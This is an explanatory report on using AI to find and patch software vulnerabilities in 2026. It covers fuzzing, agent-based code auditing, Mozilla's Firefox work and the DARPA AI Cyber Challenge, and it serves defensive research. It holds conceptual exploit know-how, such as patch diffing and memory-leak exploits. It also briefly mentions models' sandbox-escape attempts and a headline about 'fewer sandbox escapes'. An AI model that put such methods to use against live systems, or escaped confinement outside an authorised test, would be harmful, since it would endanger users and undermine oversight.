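# Using AI to clear software vulnerability backlogs before attackers gain the same tools

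## Three backlogs of software flaws and the case for clearing them early

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to make the program do something its owner forbids, such as reveal a password. Programmers have always written such flaws by mistake, and until recently finding them took scarce experts a lot of time. Since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview, AI has found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), a survey of the names people have coined for this surge in discoveries. One proposed response is to search the world's important software with AI now and fix the flaws it finds before criminals and hostile states have equally good tools. How well this could work depends on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

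### The life of one flaw

Suppose a small free program called Parrot runs on office printers to confirm that a computer is still connected. The computer sends a word and its length, and Parrot sends the word back. Normally, the computer sends "hello" and the number 5. But Parrot never checks that the number matches the word, so a stranger who sends "hello" and the number 5,000 gets back "hello" and the next 4,995 characters in the printer's memory, which may include a password or part of a confidential letter.

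The missing comparison is the vulnerability, and the stranger's message is an exploit, a working method of using it. The flaw is a zero-day as long as no fix exists, which is usually because Parrot's developers do not know about it. Parrot is open-source, so anyone may read and reuse its code. It has one maintainer, a person, often a volunteer, who reviews and releases changes to a project. Suppose a researcher notices the flaw and writes to the maintainer, who fixes it with a patch, in this case an added line of code that rejects any number larger than the word's length.

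Releasing a patch doesn't protect a printer that still runs the old version. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the US standards agency's manual, defines patching as applying a change to software already installed. That job falls to whoever runs the printers. The maintainer also obtains a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The number is useful because it gives software makers, scanning tools and defenders a common name for the same flaw, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* explains.

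### Where the work piles up

People often speak of "the vulnerability backlog" as if it were one pile. Parrot's flaw passes through three.

The missing check spends years in the stock of undiscovered flaws, which nobody can count directly. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research group Talos, traces most of the year's findings to old code in well-known products and in the shared libraries on which many other programs depend. Programmers also add to the stock whenever they write new code. In March 2026 a developer on LWN, a news site for the Linux community, guessed that people were now reporting bugs faster than they wrote them and hoped that the reports were "purging a long backlog". rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, provided that projects examine new code just as closely before accepting it.

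Once the researcher's report reaches the software maker, the flaw joins the backlog of unfixed reports. Dontje says large software makers can handle the pressure for now, while reports are flooding open-source projects. One company's figures suggest how little of this backlog outsiders see. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Its public ledger opened with 1,611 entries and has not grown since, and 126 of those became published CVEs, according to The Next Web. The public catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how much work is waiting, though the difference doesn't measure the number of unrepaired flaws, because some findings may be false alarms and makers may have fixed others without publicity.

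When the maintainer releases the patch, the flaw joins the backlog of uninstalled patches and stays there for as long as any printer runs the old version. This backlog was already growing before the surge of 2026. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024, according to Verizon's annual breach report, which Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* cites. There are good reasons for some of the delay. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, an organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, update other software that works with the program, or train its staff. Patching in a hurry is also risky. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler relay reporting that the rush to patch was itself breaking things.

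AI discovery reduces the number of undiscovered flaws but adds to the backlog of unfixed reports. When maintainers fix the reported flaws, the backlog of uninstalled patches grows too. Suppose an AI tool finds ten flaws a month in Parrot and the maintainer can repair two. After a year, the tool has found 120 flaws, of which 24 have patches and 96 are still waiting for the maintainer. If a second tool helps the maintainer repair all ten each month, no reports pile up, but the people who run the printers have 120 patches to install in a year. In both cases, a printer becomes safer only when somebody updates it.

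### What 100,000 CVEs measure

By 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year, more than double the total for all of 2025. Hendrix and Faler take the figure from The Register, a technology news site. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the count to the American security firm VulnCheck, which also says researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

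Other counts show a jump of about the same size, with slightly different timing. The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI progress, adds up to 47,801 CVEs for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December. That would put the hundred-thousandth CVE of 2026 about a week later than The Register did. The monthly figure rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. The change could be steeper for a single company. By Dontje's figures, Microsoft's monthly security release averaged about 100 advisories before June and contained 1,415 in October.

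These figures are a poor measure of danger, because a CVE records little more than that somebody has disclosed a flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the software makers, researchers and other bodies with authority to issue CVE numbers should assign one whether or not a fix exists. They should not assign one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, so a flaw in a bank's private software normally stays out of the catalogue. When many products contain the same faulty code, they share a single number. Parrot's flaw would count once whether it affected one printer or ten million.

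The count also depends on reporting habits. Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* lists three drivers: how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations may assign records, and how readily they file. All three have changed. The CVE Program let more organisations issue numbers, which by itself raised the total, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that some issuers have been working through paperwork backlogs of their own. SecurityBrief US reported that forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, attributed the rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting, including a 3,119 percent increase in VulnCheck's activity as an issuer. They saw no broad decline in software quality behind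 the rise.

Reporting habits also distort the baseline. The Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes, which Epoch AI says led to high totals in 2024 and 2025. Without those additions, the jump in 2026 would look larger.

In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, jgamblin judged that under 1 percent of the more than 4,300 CVEs that certain issuing bodies added above the forecast between January and April called for immediate action, and concluded that "Volume is not burden". That may be right for an administrator deciding what to install first, but it is much less convincing for a maintainer, who has to read each report to know whether it is urgent. The analysis also stops in April, before most of the surge.

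The surge includes serious flaws as well as trivial ones. Epoch AI's table has 304 CVEs rated "critical" in October 2025 and 1,609 in October 2026, a fivefold rise, while the total for all CVEs rose fourfold. But a severity score rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how far the damage might reach, not whether anyone has tried to use it. In Dontje's comparison, confirmed use in attacks grew by 37 percent while the catalogue grew by 105 percent.

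### The case for acting early, and the worry

The argument for a fast clean-up is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have the AI systems to find them. Finding Parrot's missing check takes the same skill whether the person looking means to fix it or to steal passwords, so any AI system good enough for one purpose is good enough for the other. But defenders can get the system first. Anthropic gave trusted partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their own software, and OpenAI began a similar programme on 7 May, as Epoch AI records. Repairs last, so an attacker who gains the same tool a year later will find that Parrot's code already has the check.

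If that is right, the work is finite. Dontje expects the number of new vulnerabilities to level off and then fall once developers have repaired the old code and built AI checks into how they write new code. A commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) was even more optimistic, arguing that the bugs had been there all along and that "now we're closing them at the fastest pace in history". The first claim is plausible for old code, but the second relies on counting disclosures as repairs.

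Even an actual repair may not last as well as the argument requires. A patch protects only the copies that receive it, and some patches are incomplete. The CVE Program's rules allow a new number for the weakness that a partial fix leaves behind. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the stock of old flaws is shrinking. In early November The Register reported, under a headline that Hendrix and Faler list, that Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Epoch AI's monthly total is consistent with that, growing by 22 percent in September, 14 percent in October and only 1 percent in November. But the daily average in the first days of December was higher than November's, and a plateau in published CVEs could equally mean that the people who check and publish them have reached their limit.

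The opposing worry is that finding flaws without fixing them gives attackers a list of flaws to exploit. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2022, before the present surge, that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to develop exploits for it. A patch can also help attackers. Anyone who compares Parrot's old version with its new one can see the added line and work out what was missing, and every printer without the update is then a target. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article on that company's threat research, that the researchers suggested attackers may gain more from using AI to compare versions, patches and announcements than from hunting for new zero-days. On this view, the head start could work against defenders, because they would spend it producing disclosures and patches that attackers would study before the updates were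 installed.

Some people inside the AI companies share this worry. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, reportedly warned in November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Experts Axios consulted expected AI to help defenders most in the long run, but only after two to three years in which attackers automate first. Some officials dislike the tone of such warnings. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in August that alarming names make a serious threat sound unsolvable. Hendrix and Faler quote her remark beside their list of 25 such names. Her point is fair, and the worry is a reason to keep discovery from getting far ahead of repair and installation, not to stop looking for flaws.

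Would slower growth in AI capability give maintainers and administrators time to repair and update critical systems before attackers gain equal tools, or would it delay the repair tools just as much and leave the old flaws unfixed?

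## How AI finds flaws in source code

How much time defenders need depends partly on how quickly and cheaply AI finds flaws. AI can improve fuzzing, the older practice of running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can also read the code, guess where it goes wrong and test the guess.

### Fuzzing, step by step

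Suppose a tester wants to fuzz Parrot, the printer program that sends back whatever word it receives. Parrot normally waits for messages from the network, so the tester first writes a harness, a short program that passes input straight to Parrot's message-reading code. The tester also supplies a few valid messages, called seeds, such as "hello" with the number 5. The fuzzer copies a seed and mutates it, or changes it at random, perhaps by dropping a letter or turning the 5 into 5,000. It then runs Parrot on the result and repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

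Most random changes lead nowhere, so a modern fuzzer keeps track of the useful ones. Before the test, a compiler adds small markers to Parrot's code that record which parts each input reaches. In a technique called coverage feedback, the fuzzer saves an input as a new seed when it reaches code that no earlier input reached. Suppose Parrot checks the first two letters of each message, one after the other, and ignores any message that doesn't begin with "PR". A computer stores each letter as one of 256 values, so guessing both at once takes about 65,536 tries. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer keeps the first input that gets the "P" right and then has only the "R" to find, so it needs about 512 tries in all.

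The last part is the crash detector. When a stranger asks for 5,000 characters, Parrot may send a normal-looking reply that contains the password instead of crashing. Testers therefore use a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which marks the memory around each piece of data as off limits and stops the program when it reads or writes there. The tester then has proof of the flaw and an input that reproduces it.

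A fuzzer can't find flaws in code that its harness never runs. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, covered only about 30 percent of a project's code on average in 2023, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. Even when a fuzzer runs a flawed line, it can miss the flaw, because the same line may be safe under one setting and dangerous under another.

Some flaws also appear only under conditions that random changes almost never produce. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. It appears only when a single frame of video has 65,536 slices, whereas frames in real videos have a handful. Each added slice runs much the same code as the one before, so coverage feedback does little to steer the fuzzer toward adding more. The flaw went undetected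 through 16 years of fuzzing and human review.

A fuzzer that relies on a crash detector finds only crashes and memory errors. If Parrot printed confidential documents for anyone who left the password blank, the fuzzer would miss the flaw because it causes neither.

### Language models as fuzzing assistants

In August 2023 Google announced that it was using language models to fill some of these gaps. Its system looked for parts of a project that seemed promising but had little coverage, and asked a model to write a harness for them. If the harness didn't compile, the model got the error messages and tried again. In an early trial this raised coverage of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, from 38 to 69 percent without human help, according to SecurityWeek. Google's engineers estimated that doing the same work by hand would take at least a day for that project and several years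 for all of OSS-Fuzz.

By November 2024 the model could also run its harnesses, correct its mistakes and look for the causes of crashes. Google (2024) reported that the system had reached more than 370,000 new lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, for two decades. The projects had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, so more hours with the old harnesses would probably not have found these flaws. The total is small beside the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix in eight years, and the models used are now several generations old.

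Models can also write the structured inputs that random mutation handles badly. Many file formats contain internal sizes and checksums, and a program rejects the file if a random change makes them inconsistent. A model that knows the format can write a file that is correct everywhere except in one chosen place. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the example of a tiny web page whose table has more than 65,535 rows and one unusual setting. The page overflowed a counter in the browser and exposed a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years.

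A model's general knowledge of file formats isn't always enough to prove a flaw. To prove flaws in CLFS, a Windows component that handles log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that supplied the layout of those files. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) argues that nobody should expect a general model to know such details.

### Agents that read code

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access. Claude first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. Many copies of Claude then each search a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. The researchers tell each copy little more than to find a vulnerability.

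To find the flaw in Parrot, an agent would read the code that builds the reply and notice that it uses the sender's number without checking it against the word. The agent would guess that a large number leaks memory, then test this by writing such a message and running Parrot with AddressSanitizer. If AddressSanitizer reported an error, the agent would write a report with steps to reproduce the problem. Otherwise, it would revise the guess and try again. Finally, a fresh copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

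This method can find flaws that take several steps of reasoning to see. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which parts of a network transmission have arrived. The code could crash only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible. Mythos Preview found that a missing check allowed numbers so extreme that the computer's arithmetic wrapped round, like an odometer passing 999,999, and both comparisons came out true. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made it better at writing patches.

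An agent that can run its own tests raises far fewer false alarms, because it discards many of its wrong guesses before a person sees them. When Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to audit code without running it, so many reports were wrong that the approach was impractical.

The method is most reliable for memory flaws because AddressSanitizer can clearly confirm them, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. Even a correct report may not concern security. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced on Firefox were true positives, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 of Anthropic's findings as security flaws and 90 as other bugs. Agents also find flaws that cause no crash. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reported in October that the issues,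 spread over 25 projects, included protections that had silently stopped working.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and its team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, developed the agent Big Sleep. It had found its first real-world flaw by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In July 2025, Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep had used intelligence about attackers' plans to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite known only to attackers, who were about to use it.

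Google now runs Big Sleep and a companion tool every 24 hours on changes to its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. In early 2026, Google also built a separate system around its Gemini model to search Chrome's existing code. The system can consult a record of Chrome's past vulnerabilities, and a "critic" agent checks its findings against developers' notes on which parts of the program should trust which. Google repeats the scans because a model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. One flaw the system found had been in Chrome for over 13 years. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, though that total includes bugs from every source.

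Google still finds fuzzing especially good at catching flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. But the flaws AI found for Mozilla include a 15-year-old one that could be triggered only by carefully combining rare conditions in distant parts of Firefox. One possible reason for the difference is that Google's agents analyse Chrome's code without running it, while Mozilla's write and run tests.

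OpenAI's agent Codex Security, originally called Aardvark, looks for flaws without fuzzing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it first writes a threat model, which describes what a program is supposed to protect. It then checks each commit (a saved change to the code) against the threat model and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from 1.2 million commits in 30 days. By June the agent had scanned over 30 million commits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

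Those are OpenAI's statements about its own product, but other companies' patches support some of its results. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a serious flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Google then fixed it. Mozilla also patched a Firefox flaw, found with GPT-5.5, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The timing suggests that some of them were relying on the same flaw, though they may have had other reasons to withdraw. OpenAI also said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 serious flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but that claim is harder to judge because the company didn't name the system.

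Microsoft's MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Some agents look for flaws, and others argue for and against each candidate. The system then merges duplicates and tries to trigger the remaining candidates. In May 2026 Microsoft credited it with helping to find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. In one, two parts of the program released the same piece of memory, and the code involved was spread over six files. The best clue was another place in the code where programmers had handled the same situation correctly.

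Microsoft also ran MDASH on a driver with 21 planted flaws. The company had never published the driver, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms, which is impressive, though the test was small. It also scored 88 percent on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, but that is weaker evidence that it can discover flaws, because it receives a description of each one in advance.

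### What Glasswing's partners found

The largest total comes from Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. After a month, most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team thought the false-alarm rate was lower than that of human testers.

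Anthropic was reporting on its own model and gave few details because many of the flaws still had no patch. It also didn't say who had rated the severity of the partners' flaws. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers checked flaws the model had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62 percent. If the partners' total also rested on the model's ratings and reviewers confirmed the same share, about 6,200 would remain, which is still a very large number for one month.

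### The Firefox comparison

The most detailed public comparison between two models is of their work on Firefox, and most of the figures come from Mozilla, the browser's maker, rather than Anthropic, the models' developer. Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox, starting with the part that runs websites' code. After twenty minutes, the model reported a serious memory flaw. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Anthropic says the effort covered nearly 6,000 files and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and released the fixes in Firefox 148.

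In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The total was about twelve times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though Anthropic describes it only as over ten times. The number of high-severity flaws rose about thirteenfold, so trivial bugs don't explain the increase.

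But Mozilla changed much more than the model between the two searches. Anthropic's staff ran the first from outside, with a simple set-up. Before the second, Mozilla built its own harness (the software that directs the agents and runs their tests) on top of its existing fuzzing systems. Its engineers chose the files and functions to search, refined the instructions and ran many searches in parallel. They also added steps to remove duplicates and send each flaw to the right person. They looked especially for sandbox escapes, which fuzzers rarely find. The sandbox is the barrier that confines a web page's code.

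The figure of 22 also understates what the earlier model could do. Mozilla says that before it had Mythos Preview, it found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities using Opus 4.6 with its new harness. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of additional flaws that Mozilla's own team found after Anthropic's first batch. However, Mythos Preview had a harder task because it searched code in which those flaws had already been fixed.

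Mozilla gives no count for both models run in the same harness on the same code, so the model's exact share of the increase is unknown. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who worked on the project, put the split between model and harness at "a cheap 50/50", according to jc-aiwiki's notes on a podcast interview.

An Anthropic test gives a rough check on Grinstead's view that much of the improvement came from the harness. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. The newer model was clearly better under equal conditions, but it caused only a little more than twice as many crashes. That fits Grinstead's view, though crashes aren't the same as confirmed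 vulnerabilities.

The 271 fixes barely show in the CVE count because Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150, including these, under three CVE identifiers. Mozilla rates many flaws by the type of crash, so a "high" rating doesn't mean it had a working exploit. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

In April, Mozilla concluded that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders are at last gaining the means to find them all. In May, it acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. The model's failed attempts to escape the sandbox may be stronger evidence for optimism. Its logs showed many attempts by a route that had worked for human researchers in earlier years, but a design change Mozilla had since made blocked them all. Such changes protect users even from flaws that nobody has found, because they block a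 whole type of attack.

### Newer models and the cost of a search

Models have continued to improve since then. On 10 November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) relayed Anthropic's report that its latest model was better at finding vulnerabilities. Some evidence also comes from outside the company. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects, and the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, signed up. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports two weeks later and spotting no false positives among them, even though the maintainer had already fixed everything that OpenAI's tools had found earlier in the year. A thorough AI search can evidently miss flaws that a later search finds with a newer model or a better harness.

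Searching for flaws with AI is cheap by the standards of security work. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, or less than $20 per run. The runs produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, probably at a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg cost about $10,000. For comparison, Google's (2026) notes for an August Chrome update list a $25,000 reward to an outside researcher for one critical flaw.

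Glasswing partners pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words or code) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. If a line of code averages ten tokens, reading a million-line program once costs about $250. Most of the bill therefore probably comes from repeated attempts, in which the model rereads code, reasons about it and runs tests. These figures exclude the cost of people's work on the results. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

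## Automatic repair and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Few open-source projects have as many people as Mozilla to repair the flaws that AI finds. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was the largest public test of whether software could also make the repairs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help.

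### How the contest worked

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects written in C or Java. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which records and analyses network traffic. Most of the flaws resembled historical ones, but the organisers wrote them afresh so that no language model could have seen the answers in training.

Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the contest, reports that the finalists' systems ran on their own for about 143 hours and that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The researchers had access to every finalist's code and to the organisers' records, but many of them belonged to the winning team, and others worked for two rival teams or for the company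 that organised the contest.

The final had 48 scored challenges. In 16 of them, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system received a code change and had to check whether the change introduced a flaw.

A system could earn up to 2 points for a proof (an input that makes the program fail), up to 6 for a patch, and 1 for judging correctly whether another tool's alert was real. It could earn up to 7 more for matching the proof, patch and alert that concerned the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for matching them wrongly. The organisers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each answer would save or waste. They halved the points for answers that arrived just before the deadline.

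A separate penalty discouraged guessing, but it was mild by a maintainer's standards. A system still kept 94 percent of its points for a challenge if half its submissions were wrong.

The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could therefore fail if a rival's proof triggered the flaw another way. Trail of Bits, which came second, points out in its comparison of the seven systems, *AIxCC finals* (2025), that a team could use its proofs in this way to lower its rivals' accuracy.

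### From a crash to a patch

If Parrot's missing check had been one of the planted flaws, a typical finalist's system would have built Parrot with a crash detector and started fuzzing it while a language model read the code and listed suspicious places. The two methods help each other. In six of the seven systems, a model also produced starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by writing a short Python program to generate them.

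Eventually one method produces a message containing "hello" and the number 5,000, and the crash detector stops Parrot. The system immediately submits this message as its proof because the points are already falling.

It then has to locate the cause. The crash report shows the line that read too much memory, where Parrot builds the reply. But the mistake is earlier, where Parrot accepts the number without checking it. These places may be only three lines apart in Parrot, but in a large program they may be in different files. Four teams gave this job to a separate agent, and three of those agents could compare several inputs that triggered the same flaw.

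Next, a model writes a patch. The system rebuilds Parrot, sends the bad message again, and usually runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Most systems then tested the patch against other inputs that trigger the bug, and two also fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes.

Finally, the system removes duplicates. Fifty messages with different numbers might all crash Parrot because of the same missing check, which one patch should fix. A system that submitted fifty patches would lose points for inaccuracy.

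Three teams also let their systems patch suspected flaws that the systems couldn't trigger. This can help when a flaw is easy to see but hard to reach. It is also risky because, without an input that triggers the flaw, the system can't confirm that the flaw is real or that the patch removes it. The three teams limited the number of these patches and submitted them late.

### Fuzzing and language models in two finalists

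The finalists differed in how much of this work they gave to language models. BugBuster, from team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing to find flaws and used models mainly to supply starting inputs. It also analysed each program to find which parts could lead to a dangerous operation, then concentrated its fuzzing there. To write patches, it used a single model-based agent, run with 16 combinations of settings and background information, and it skipped the projects' own tests.

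RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave language models a much larger role. Its agents and some conventional analysis tools listed possible bugs, and it used a model's confidence in its own answers to help filter out weak candidates. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspicious line, and another tried to turn that input into one that triggered the flaw. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, which passed useful inputs to the agents.

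BugBuster scored 70.1 points for proofs and RoboDuck 54.3. BugBuster earned 49.1 points in C to RoboDuck's 22.7, while RoboDuck's 31.6 points in Java were the most any team earned. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the contest's flaws and found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, which may explain the difference. The Java programs tended to need more carefully structured inputs, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

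The patch scores are weaker evidence about the two designs. RoboDuck earned 101.6 points and BugBuster 14.2, but BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Only 32 percent of the patches RoboDuck submitted were correct, and the resulting penalty dropped it from second place to third. It also scored little after the fourth of the final's seven phases.

The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, used both methods and ran eight different patching agents. It scored 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than second-place Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, because Atlantis kept working throughout the final while several rivals broke down. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably disrupted two of the other leading systems. The main scheduling computer of another finalist, Lacrosse, ran out of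 memory and never recovered. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Language models still made a difference. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges that pointed the system to a recent code change. Models could read the change and work out what input would reach the flaw, even when the program first decompressed the input or checked it against a complicated pattern.

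### What the final found

The seven systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA first announced that they had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77 percent, and patched 43. After a recount, the contest's administrator corrected the total to 63. According to the corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 86 percent of the flaws and patched 68 percent. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast released six weeks after the final, uses the old total, so both rates are still in circulation.

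The corrected announcement also wrongly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The 43 flaws are 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of the 54 that the teams found.

These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it. An organisation that ran a single system should expect lower totals. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading office documents, which held seven of the planted flaws.

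The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, and every team found at least one. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched, and a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, gives 27 confirmed flaws. The higher counts probably come from checks made after the final.

These flaws are better evidence about ordinary software because nobody planted them for a system to find. The maintainers of one project found and fixed one of the flaws at about the same time as a system found it, a small example of rediscovery.

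On average, a system submitted a patch in 45 minutes. DARPA's announcement gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", while Kathleen Fisher, then head of the DARPA office responsible, said in the podcast that it was per "successful task". Neither defines a task, which might be a patch, a proof or a verdict on an alert, so the figure isn't necessarily the cost of a finished repair. It also presumably excludes the two years the teams spent building their systems.

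Between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final, the share of planted flaws that the systems found more than doubled, and the share they patched nearly tripled. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams in the semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, 11 in C and four in Java. They also found one real bug, in SQLite. DARPA later put the semifinal rates at 37 percent found and 25 percent patched, which implies about 60 planted flaws.

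Some of that improvement came from rule changes. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw on its own before it could get credit for patching it, which hurt systems that were better at repair than discovery. The final dropped this requirement and gave teams more control over their computers and budgets.

### How far the results apply to ordinary software

Planted flaws aren't a random sample of real ones. The organisers wanted to cover many kinds of software, so they didn't make every flaw difficult, and ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63. A few were artificial backdoors containing the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them. But there were seven Java flaws that no system could patch, including four that made a program loop forever. Most of the systems depended on crash reports to find the cause of a flaw, and a program that hangs gives little indication of which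 line is at fault.

The contest also spared the systems much of the preparation that ordinary software needs. Every scored project came with working build instructions and at least one fuzzing harness, and the organisers did not score five projects that lacked a harness. Small irregularities still caused trouble. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux computers, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded a correct proof of the flaw.

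Money was less of a constraint than it would be for a volunteer. Zhang and colleagues put the available budget at hundreds of dollars per challenge and note that small projects need a cheap tool that runs on one machine. Two-thirds of the scored challenges also specified which code change to examine. That is realistic for checking new code but makes the results less informative about old code, where most of the backlog lies.

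### The systems after the contest

The teams had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, and all seven had done so by late September 2025. But the following March, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven were still largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. Trail of Bits had tried to avoid this problem by releasing a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

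Chin and colleagues built a framework that lets people run such systems on their own computers. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them high severity. That is far fewer than the thousands of findings from Project Glasswing, but anyone is free to inspect and change the tools.

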